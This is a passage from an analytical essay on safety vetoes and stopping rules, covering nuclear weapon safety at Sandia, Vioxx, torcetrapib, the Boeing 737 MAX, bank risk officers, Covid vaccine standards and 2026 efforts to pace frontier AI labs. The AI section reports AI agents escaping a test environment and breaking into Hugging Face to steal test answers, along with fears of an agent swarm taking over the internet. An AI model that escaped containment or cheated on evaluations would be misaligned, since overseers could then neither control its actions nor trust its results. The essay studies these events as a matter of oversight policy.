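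- **In normal conditions**, such as storage and transport, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- **In an accident**, such as a crash or fire, one in a million.

Engineers can't check these numbers by trial and error, because to be 95 percent confident that the risk in an accident was below one in a million, they would have to put weapons through about three million accidents without an explosion. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, says designers instead rely on passive safety features. One switch, the strong link, blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a unique signal. Another part, the weak link, is essential for detonation, but heat destroys it before the strong link can fail, so a fire should disable the weapon before it can cause a detonation.

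These limits were for new designs, but the armed forces still had thousands of older weapons. Peurifoy became Sandia's head of weapon development in 1973 and reviewed them. Within three months he told his superior, Glenn Fowler, that every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft needed new safety devices. He said that nobody could keep presuming these weapons were safe, though he did not claim they were unsafe. His position put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to leave them as they were.

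Fowler agreed, but Sandia's other vice-presidents were indifferent or hostile when they heard the proposal in February 1974. The strongest opponents feared for the laboratory's reputation, since a refit would imply that it had been wrong about safety for years. Fowler and Peurifoy then took the proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission. In November 1974 Fowler signed a letter on the "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile" to Major General Ernest Graves, the commission official responsible for military weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes a copy. Fowler warned that charred plastic or melted solder could carry electricity around the old safety switches. He asked the government to refit or retire the weapons, and meanwhile to load them onto aircraft only when national security absolutely required it.

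The letter made it hard for officials to say later that nobody had warned them, but most of the old weapons stayed in service. Refits would have used money the armed forces wanted for new weapons. Between 1975 and 1990, Sandia's staff briefed more than 5,000 people on the danger, using burned circuit boards to show how fire could turn an insulator into a conductor. In 1980, a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at an air base in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

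Peurifoy's side did better with new weapons. The first bombs with the modern electrical safety system entered service in 1976, and from 1979 some also had conventional explosives that were much harder to set off by accident.

In 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress about their concerns, and newspapers reported the dispute. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Air Force to remove the short-range attack missile, one of the older weapons, from bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee also commissioned a study from three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford. In December the panel recommended the modern electrical safety system for every American nuclear weapon, since only about half had it.

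Peurifoy's campaign mattered, but so did the end of the Cold War, because the Air Force gave up much less by taking a missile off alert in 1990 than it would have in 1974. The end of the Cold War does not explain why the government chose this missile or why Drell's panel recommended this safety system. Sandia's engineers had been arguing for both choices for years.

The written standard let Peurifoy ask officials to show that a particular bomb met the limit, instead of having to prove that it would explode. He could keep asking after each refusal. Drug trials use stopping rules written in advance for a similar reason, and AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to set such rules for dangerous capabilities. Designers of new weapons had to meet the standard from the start, when safety features are cheapest to add. The standard had little effect on old weapons until Congress and the press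 took an interest, because Sandia could not order the armed forces to change them.

Peurifoy also had time to wait. He spent 39 years at Sandia and retired as a vice-president, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*. None of the old weapons exploded by accident during his campaign. This does not show that he was wrong about them, just as 24 successful flights did not show that the shuttle's O-rings were safe.

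## Who can say stop: drug trials, aircraft and banks

Robert Peurifoy had a written safety standard to support him, but he still had to persuade the armed forces to apply it. In a large drug trial, the company usually appoints a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who can recommend ending the trial. They see unblinded results, so they know which patients are taking the new drug. Aircraft makers and banks also have people whose job is to say no, but the company that wants to go ahead usually pays their salaries.

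The painkiller Vioxx is a good test of how much such arrangements matter, because its manufacturer, Merck, explained away a warning about the drug in 2000 but acted on a similar one within days in 2004.

### What Merck's scientists knew about Vioxx

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can make the stomach bleed. They block both COX-1, an enzyme that keeps the stomach working normally and helps blood to clot, and COX-2, an enzyme that causes pain and swelling. Vioxx blocked only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its selling point was safety. PBS (2004) described Pfizer's Celebrex, which worked in the same way, as Vioxx's main competitor. Celebrex had been on sale for about six months when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999.

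Testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) describes what Merck's scientists wrote to one another before then. In November 1996 they discussed whether patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks than patients on older painkillers, which make clots less likely. In early 1997 they discussed how to design a large trial. If patients could take aspirin, Vioxx might lose its advantage of being easier on the stomach. If they could not, one scientist warned, heart attacks among the Vioxx patients might "kill the drug". In their emails, the scientists also considered excluding people with weak hearts. By April 1998 they had evidence that drugs like Vioxx reduce a substance that stops blood cells from clumping, so Vioxx itself might cause clots.

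Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, told the senators that in these emails the scientists were worrying about how a trial would turn out. He did not mention anyone asking Merck to hold the drug back, so it would be a stretch to call the emails dissent.

The FDA's medical reviewer had a similar worry. In the short trials before approval, 12 of 1,631 patients taking Vioxx at the usual doses or higher had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate was three times as high, but with only one event in the placebo group, the difference could easily have been chance. She wrote that settling the question would take more data, and the FDA approved the drug without them.

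### The VIGOR trial and its monitoring board

Merck had started a larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999. It gave 4,047 arthritis patients Vioxx and 4,029 naproxen, and followed them for eight months on average. Vioxx was much easier on the stomach, but patients taking it had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patients a year, about five times the 0.15 among those on naproxen.

Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that treating 1,000 patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent about 24 stomach or gut events, eight of them severe, and cause six heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, while most people recover fully from the stomach events. A doctor could still reasonably have prescribed Vioxx to a patient with stomach problems and a healthy heart, if both knew about the risk.

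Merck argued that Vioxx did not harm the heart and that naproxen had protected it. Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole difference in heart attack rates between the two drugs. In 1996 Merck's scientists had assumed that aspirin, which thins the blood more effectively, prevents 25 to 30 percent. If naproxen had prevented 30 percent, the rate on Vioxx would still have been about three and a half times the rate on neither drug. In September 2001 the FDA told Merck that its explanation was hypothetical and called one of its press releases "simply incomprehensible".

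VIGOR's monitoring board noticed the heart problems while the trial was running. According to NPR's *Timeline* (2007), the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, pressed in January 2000 for an immediate analysis. Merck wanted to wait and combine the results with those of other trials. Weinblatt and Merck agreed in February to analyse the heart problems that investigators had reported by the 10th of that month, which was at least a month before the last patient left the trial.

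Weinblatt got his analysis, but its early cut-off left out later events. The article that presented VIGOR to doctors in November 2000 omitted three heart attacks. Singh objected that the article gave complete data on the drug's benefits for the stomach but incomplete data on its risks to the heart. Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major COX-2 drugs, defended the study, telling Pharm Exec that the board itself had chosen the cut-off date.

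The board's independence was also in doubt. On 7 February, during these discussions, Weinblatt declared that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. Eight days later he agreed to a new consulting contract with the company. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research for the public, notes that people later raised questions about other members' conflicts of interest too. Weinblatt has said that he exercised his independent medical judgment throughout. He had asked for the analysis himself, so his financial ties did not keep him silent. They may have made him readier to compromise, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a good reason to choose a chair without such ties.

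### The heart trial that Merck never ran

A large trial designed to measure heart attacks could have settled the argument. Merck considered one, and Singh testified that the company announced a 30,000-patient study in November 2001 but never started it. He quoted a slide from a meeting of senior executives, first reported by The New York Times: "At present, there is no compelling marketing need for such a study." According to the slide, the results would also come too late for the "critical period", and the implied message was "not favorable".

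Merck could have kept selling Vioxx during the trial, but a marketing department would still have seen a risk to sales. Doctors would have taken the start of a trial as a sign that the company had doubts, at a time when Celebrex's sales staff were calling on them too. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003.

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the agency did not change the label for Vioxx until April 2002, after long negotiations with the company. The new label listed the heart attacks under "Precautions" instead of in a prominent warning. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

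### The APPROVe trial

Merck was running a trial called APPROVe in the hope of advertising Vioxx for another use, stopping growths in the colon from coming back. Karha and Topol, who reviewed the evidence against the drug, note that the trial excluded anyone with a history of heart disease. After about 18 months of treatment, patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. The outside monitoring board recommended stopping the trial. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, met its officials the next day, and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September.

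The new evidence was less new than it looked. These are the rates of heart attack and stroke that Psaty gave for both trials, with other cardiovascular deaths included for VIGOR:

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| End of trial | March 2000 | September 2004 |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison group took | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Events per 100 patients a year, Vioxx | 1.30 | 1.08 |
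| Events per 100 patients a year, comparison | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Difference | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The extra harm in APPROVe was nearly the same as in VIGOR. But APPROVe compared the drug with a placebo, which cannot protect anyone's heart, so Merck could no longer use the explanation it had given for VIGOR. APPROVe also tested the ordinary dose. In 2000, the company could have told itself that the problem concerned only a higher dose that few patients needed for long.

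The board's advice therefore came with much better evidence than Weinblatt had in 2000, and it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from that of the evidence. The timing suggests that the board mattered. In August, Graham had reported a study of patients' records in which Vioxx users had more heart attacks than Celebrex users, and Merck kept selling the drug. By his account, senior FDA managers saw no outstanding safety problem as late as 22 September. Five days later, Merck telephoned the agency about the board's decision.

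The board could only advise Merck to end a trial, though. Merck itself chose to withdraw Vioxx, when it could have ended the trial and kept selling the drug with a stronger warning. It must have known that lawyers would read the board's advice.

Merck's APPROVe trial was not designed to detect heart attacks, and Singh called its result a "lucky break for patients". A Merck trial of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease had no monitoring board.

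The four-year gap did great harm. Graham estimated that Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused 88,000 to 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* gives a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the excess risk from a trial of up to three years to all 80 million people who took the drug, many of them presumably for much less time.

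### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer hoped it would prevent heart attacks. The company needed a successful new drug because its patents were expiring. The Sun Journal reported that the expirations would cost Pfizer $14 billion in annual sales between 2005 and 2007, and that its best-selling drug, Lipitor, might lose protection by 2010. Pfizer was hurrying more because of these expirations than because of any particular rival, although torcetrapib would have been the first drug of its kind.

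The main trial, ILLUMINATE, gave about 7,500 people torcetrapib with Lipitor and another 7,500 Lipitor alone. In the last week of November 2006, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to ask the FDA for approval, according to Patient Care Online. On 2 December, the monitoring board told Pfizer that 82 people had died in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the Lipitor-only group, and recommended ending the trial. Pfizer announced the same day that it was stopping every trial of torcetrapib. It had reportedly spent $800 million on the drug, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (2006).

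The board had to decide whether the difference could be luck. Suppose torcetrapib had no effect on survival. The two groups were the same size, so each of the 133 deaths was as likely to fall in one as in the other, like 133 tosses of a coin. The gap between heads and tails in n tosses has a standard deviation of √n, so the size of the observed gap, in standard deviations, is

(82 − 51) / √133 = 31 / 11.53 ≈ 2.7

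A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.007). The preset rule was to stop the trial if p fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 2.58 standard deviations. With 80 deaths in the torcetrapib group instead of 82, the gap would have been 2.53 standard deviations, and the trial would not yet have reached the limit for stopping.

A stricter limit than the customary 0.05 makes sense for a board that checks the data repeatedly, since each check is another opportunity for an alarming gap to appear by chance. But with a stricter limit, more people may die before the trial reaches it. The board still acted early in this case. NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days, although Pfizer had planned an average of four and a half years. If the excess had continued at the same rate, roughly 60 more people would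 have died.

Pfizer deserves some credit for its speed, but the decision was easier than it might appear, because the $800 million was gone whatever the company did next. Stopping meant giving up the future income from torcetrapib, and a drug that seemed to kill heart patients had little chance of approval. DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006) quotes the FDA as fully supporting the halt. Merck had a harder decision with Vioxx in 2000, because the drug was already earning money and some doctors believed the company's explanation about naproxen.

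### Why monitoring boards work

A board can see which group in a trial is doing worse, but executives and the doctors treating the patients normally cannot, so a Pfizer executive could be cheerful in front of investors a few days before a trial ended. The secrecy exists to keep the trial fair, but it also prevents people at the company from spending months preparing an explanation for a result before they see it. At Merck, by contrast, people had been discussing the effect of older painkillers on the heart since 1996 and had an explanation ready.

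Because the limit is fixed in advance, the board doesn't have to argue under pressure about how much evidence is enough. Thiokol's engineers lost that kind of argument on the night before the Challenger launch. Merck had not made heart attacks one of VIGOR's safety outcomes at the start, so the trial had no such limit for them, and Weinblatt had to negotiate over whether and when to count them.

Graham complained to the senators that the FDA treated a drug on the market as safe until someone showed with 95 percent certainty that it was not. The limit in ILLUMINATE was even stricter, but it worked because the trial had 15,000 participants and could supply the proof. A heavy burden of proof does less damage when somebody is obliged to collect the evidence. With Vioxx, the only company likely to pay for the decisive trial did not want to see its result.

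Outside members have less to lose by recommending a halt because they have other jobs and their promotions do not depend on the drug. This is an advantage only if they have no other financial ties to the company.

A board has little formal authority to stop a trial, since the company makes the decision, but its authority is strong in practice because overruling it would be so dangerous for the company. A company that carried on would have to explain to the regulator, and later perhaps to a jury, why it went against written advice from its own experts. Drug companies kept these boards even in the 2020 race for Covid-19 vaccines.

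The boards' authority also ends with the trial. No board monitored the millions of people who took Vioxx on prescription. Psaty thought Merck's conflict of interest over whether to withdraw its own product was "almost insurmountable", and proposed that an independent group make such decisions.

Stopping without a proper procedure can also do harm. In *ADAPT*, the cardiologist Steven Nissen (2006) criticized the early end of a trial testing whether two painkillers, Celebrex and naproxen, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. The investigators stopped it amid the alarm over Vioxx and Celebrex, before its own data supported a conclusion. Nissen argued that this left results nobody could reliably interpret. The participants had taken the risk of the experiment, and doctors learned little from it.

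### Danuglipron: a halt without a known objector

A company in a race sometimes stops without anyone visibly arguing for it. On 14 April 2025 Pfizer stopped developing danuglipron, a weight-loss pill meant for a crowded and lucrative market. One of more than 1,400 participants in its trials had shown signs of a possible liver injury from the drug. The person had no symptoms and recovered after stopping the pill. Across all participants, raised liver enzymes were about as common as with similar drugs already on sale.

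A single case can be a good reason to abandon a product. If one user in 1,400 had such an injury, a million users would have about 700. One case is too few to estimate the rate well, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 4,000 per million. The upper end would be disastrous for a pill that healthy-looking people might take for years, and ruling it out would have taken much larger trials.

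Pfizer said that it had considered all the data and recent advice from regulators. It also had commercial reasons that it did not stress, since danuglipron was a late entrant and Pfizer had another obesity drug in development. Reuters' *Pfizer ends development of weight-loss pill danuglipron* reports that the company had already dropped an earlier, twice-daily version in late 2023, after most patients left a trial because of nausea and other side effects. Someone inside the company may have argued hard for stopping, but there is no public record of it, and the known causes are probably enough to explain the decision. Because a drug company has to prove safety to a regulator before it can sell anything, a worrying result can end a project even if no one inside objects.

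### Boeing's authorized representatives

WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes how Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

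The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States and delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules. They can refuse approval, so they formally have more power than a drug trial's monitoring board. But Boeing pays them, and they work alongside colleagues who need the approval to stay on schedule.

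In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who served as the regulator's representatives. More than 520 responded. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, reports that 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had felt it in more than one situation. They mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of serving as both Boeing's expert and the regulator's representative.

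When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he pointed out that 97 percent of the staff understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be true, but together they are rather damning, because a large minority felt undue pressure even though nearly everyone knew how to report it.

The survey does not show that any particular representative approved something unsafe because of pressure. But AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that some representatives failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the MAX safer. In some cases, a representative had raised a concern inside Boeing that never reached the agency. Employees can feel they have done their duty once they have told a manager, an option that an outside board does not have.

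Boeing's defenders could argue that the arrangement is practical because its engineers know the aircraft better than any civil servant. That expertise is a good reason to have the engineers do the checking, but it does little to justify letting the people they check control their careers. Release reviews at frontier labs face the same difficulty.

The problem continued after the crashes. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on these employees. A later Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers describes an employee who was responsible both for testing engines on the FAA's behalf and for preparing the same engines to pass, which he said would "cross a line that should not be crossed".

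### Edward Pierson's request to stop the line

At the MAX factory in Renton, near Seattle, no one had a role like an authorized representative's in overseeing the pace of work. In June 2018 the factory was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Edward Pierson, a senior manager there and a retired Navy captain, emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. He wrote that exhausted employees were skipping established procedures, that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside, and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked Campbell to halt the line until the workers had caught up.

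Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first, but it took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. When Pierson said that the military would stop in such conditions, Campbell answered, by Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Production kept rising, and Pierson retired early that August. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg. In February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, he wrote to the board of directors, which did not reply.

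Campbell had the authority to stop the line and was also responsible for delivering the planes on time. To grant a request to halt, he would have had to put his own schedule at risk over a general worry, with no agreed threshold for stopping. He could agree with the worry, as he did in his email, and do little about it.

There is no evidence that the problems Pierson described caused either crash, and he did not know about the flaw in MCAS. Stopping the line in 2018 would probably not have prevented the crashes unless it had led someone to look at the software. Boeing cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 in April 2019, after regulators had grounded the MAX. It suspended production in January 2020, 18 months after Pierson had asked it to. Its stated reasons were the roughly 400 undelivered planes in storage and the uncertain date of the MAX's return, not the problems he had described.

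### Risk officers at banks

A single crash or drug may be unusual, but banking offers many similar companies that faced the same shock. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest publicly listed bank holding companies in the United States, the parent companies that own banks. A bank's chief risk officer is supposed to restrain traders and lenders competing for business, but some risk officers have much more standing than others.

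Ellul and Yerramilli collected details of each bank's organization by hand and combined them into an index of how strong and independent its risk managers were. A bank scores higher, for instance, if its chief risk officer is a senior executive whose pay is closer to the chief executive's. Pay is a fair sign of whether colleagues have to listen to the risk officer.

Banks that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had less risk of very large losses in 2007 and 2008. In the version of the study that Ellul and Yerramilli published in 2013, these banks also had fewer loans in default during the crisis, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets later. The caution of banks with strong risk managers therefore does not seem to have reduced their profits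 over the whole period, although it may have done so in the boom years.

A cautious board might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, even if the officer added nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences in caution between banks. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risks had influenced its present controls. The result held after both checks.

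These checks cannot rule out the possibility that a bank's leaders changed their attitude to risk. A new chief executive who decides that the bank has been reckless may promote the risk officer and sell the bank's worst assets in the same year. The study also measures risk officers' standing in the organization, not what they said, so it cannot show that any of them talked a bank out of a deal. It makes it likely that standing and independence help, but it does not show how much.

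One of the regional banks that failed in 2023 had gone without a chief risk officer for an extended period beforehand, according to RMA, an association of bank risk managers. The vacancy may have let the bank take risks that someone would otherwise have challenged, or its leaders may have left the post empty because they did not want to be challenged.

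## Getting competitors to slow down together

A monitoring board or a risk officer can hold back only one company, so its chief executive can still argue that a rival will go ahead. A rule that binds every rival removes that argument. In the earlier inequality, such a rule lowers q, the chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway. It also lowers L, the loss from delay, because a company cannot fall behind rivals that are waiting too.

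In the example with $100 million of expected harm, the company had reason to launch when q was 0.5 and L was $80 million. If a rule cuts q to 0.1 and L to $20 million, waiting averts $90 million of harm at a cost of $20 million, so the company should wait.

### When rivals need a penalty and when they need reassurance

Some rivals would break any promise to wait, while others would gladly keep one if they could be sure their competitors would too. The table gives invented payoffs for one company in each situation. Higher numbers are better, and the company's rival faces the same payoffs.

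| This company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Waits | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Waits | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2, when they could both have waited and got 3. A penalty of 1.5 for racing can solve this. A company that races then gets 2.5 if its rival waits and 0.5 if its rival races, so waiting is better in both cases.

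In the assurance game, each company would rather wait if the other does. If x is the chance that the rival waits, the expected payoff is 4x + (1 − x) from waiting and 3x + 2(1 − x) from racing, so waiting is better when x is above one half. Good evidence that the rival is waiting is therefore enough to get each company to wait, without a penalty.

### The Covid-19 vaccine race

In summer 2020 several drug companies were racing to produce a Covid-19 vaccine, and President Donald Trump wanted one before the election on 3 November. On 22 August he accused the "deep state" at the FDA of trying to delay results until after the vote. The next day the agency authorized treatment with blood plasma from people who had recovered, although senior government scientists had argued that the evidence was too weak. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, publicly exaggerated the benefit and then apologized.

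Many scientists feared that the agency would treat a vaccine the same way. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine division, said that month that he would resign if it authorized an unproven one. On 8 September nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, pledged to apply for authorization only after a large, final-stage (phase 3) trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Two days later eight senior career officials at the FDA wrote in *USA Today* that they would follow the science. They warned that political interference would make the public lose trust in the agency.

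The FDA, unlike the pledge, defined how much evidence was enough. It wanted a median follow-up of two months, meaning that at least half of the people in a trial had gone two months or more since their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The rule made authorization before the election practically impossible, and the White House held up the guidance for two weeks. Trump said the rule sounded like "a political move". The FDA had already told the companies what it expected, and on 6 October it published the rule in a briefing paper for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day.

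Pfizer's chief executive had been promising an answer by the end of October on whether the company's vaccine worked. On 16 October he said that the company would not apply for authorization before the third week of November. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, applied on 20 November and received authorization on 11 December. Moderna received authorization for its vaccine a week later.

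The regulators' resistance preceded these delays, but it was not the only possible cause, since Pfizer had no results by election day. Pfizer had originally planned to check the data after 32 people in the trial had caught Covid. It dropped that check after talks with the FDA and left samples untested until just after the election, by which time there were 94 cases. The vaccine turned out to be about 95 percent effective, so roughly 30 of the first 32 cases would have been in the placebo group, and a positive result in October was quite possible. The two-month rule and the change of plan together probably delayed Pfizer's application by three or four weeks. The plasma decision is a fair comparison because the same agency made it under the same president, but without a published standard to constrain it.

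The companies had their own reasons to cooperate, because a bad vaccine from one could have put people off all of them. That shared risk made the race more like the assurance game. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who would probably or definitely take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September. The pledge had no penalty, but the FDA could refuse any company that applied too early, so the companies didn't have to rely much on each other to keep it.

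Russia, which was outside the arrangement, approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August, after tests on only 76 people and before any phase 3 trial. This did not restart the race in the United States, because Russia could not sell the vaccine there without the FDA's permission. A joint rule therefore has to bind only the competitors who could win what the others are racing for.

### What the two-month rule cost

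By mid-December Covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, and critics of the FDA argued that people had died because of its caution. They were probably right that some had. If starting vaccinations earlier had prevented even 5 percent of deaths over 30 days at that rate, it would have saved 3,000 people. The real number is hard to estimate, because doses were scarce at first and a vaccine takes a couple of weeks to protect anyone.

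Authorizing the vaccine just before the election, over the objections of the FDA's scientists, might also have led millions of people to refuse it. That could easily have caused more deaths than the earlier start would have prevented, although nobody can test this. The rule did not cause the whole delay, since Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

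### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Frontier labs have no regulator equivalent to the FDA. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who points out that no US law explicitly stops a company from letting AI systems build ever better successors without limit, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

How to get competitors to slow down together was the main worry behind *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of competing labs published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,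 and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down. The head of policy at an AI advocacy group told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day, when it had 1,134, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. It is surprising that almost a quarter of the first signers withheld their names, because leaders at several AI companies supported the statement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's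 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Leaders could easily support the statement because doing so did not put them behind their competitors. Researchers who want their own employer to do more can apply stronger pressure, for example by threatening to leave.

Axios and Hammond both describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. To address this, Hammond wants an industry body, with a narrow antitrust exemption, that would check the labs' safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. He thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone at a frontier lab to work on making models more capable, and that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to follow. He adds that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than two weeks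 before.

They disagree mostly about the payoffs. If a lab's leaders think racing ahead might ruin them along with everyone else, winning alone is worth less to them, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Evidence of danger can therefore make joint restraint easier, as it did in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, the head of Anthropic argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents pursued a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

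Amodei did not propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team from outside the company ongoing access like an employee's, so that the team can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
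3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators. The other two steps need the cooperation of rivals or governments.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". None of these replies contained a speed limit, a date or a penalty.

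It is hard to say how much employees influenced this. They had published their statement six weeks earlier, and Amodei's essay links to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) places his remark in a wider debate inside the company. But the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the executives directly, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The attack and the political pressure made slowing down urgent, though staff who had argued for it probably made the idea respectable.

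### What has followed

| Proposal | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | A team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began work in October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Four outside groups signed agreements in November, each for a specific task |
| Common standards and speed limits | Six companies signed a voluntary accord, but had no common speed limit |
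| Global coordination | The United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

The voluntary accord came out of a White House meeting on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord gives evaluators a reason to be inside the companies, but it does nothing to slow the companies down.

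*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development generally. Amodei said Anthropic had already taken some first steps by itself. OpenAI had paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack. Neither company's decision depended on what a rival did.

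### Evaluators inside the labs

In the assurance game, a lab might slow down if someone it trusted could confirm that its rivals had slowed down too. Embedded evaluators could provide that confirmation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, since the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the example supports it.

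Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team was starting to get employee-like access. METR's first report from inside, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed three weeks later and shows how difficult the arrangement is. According to the report, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

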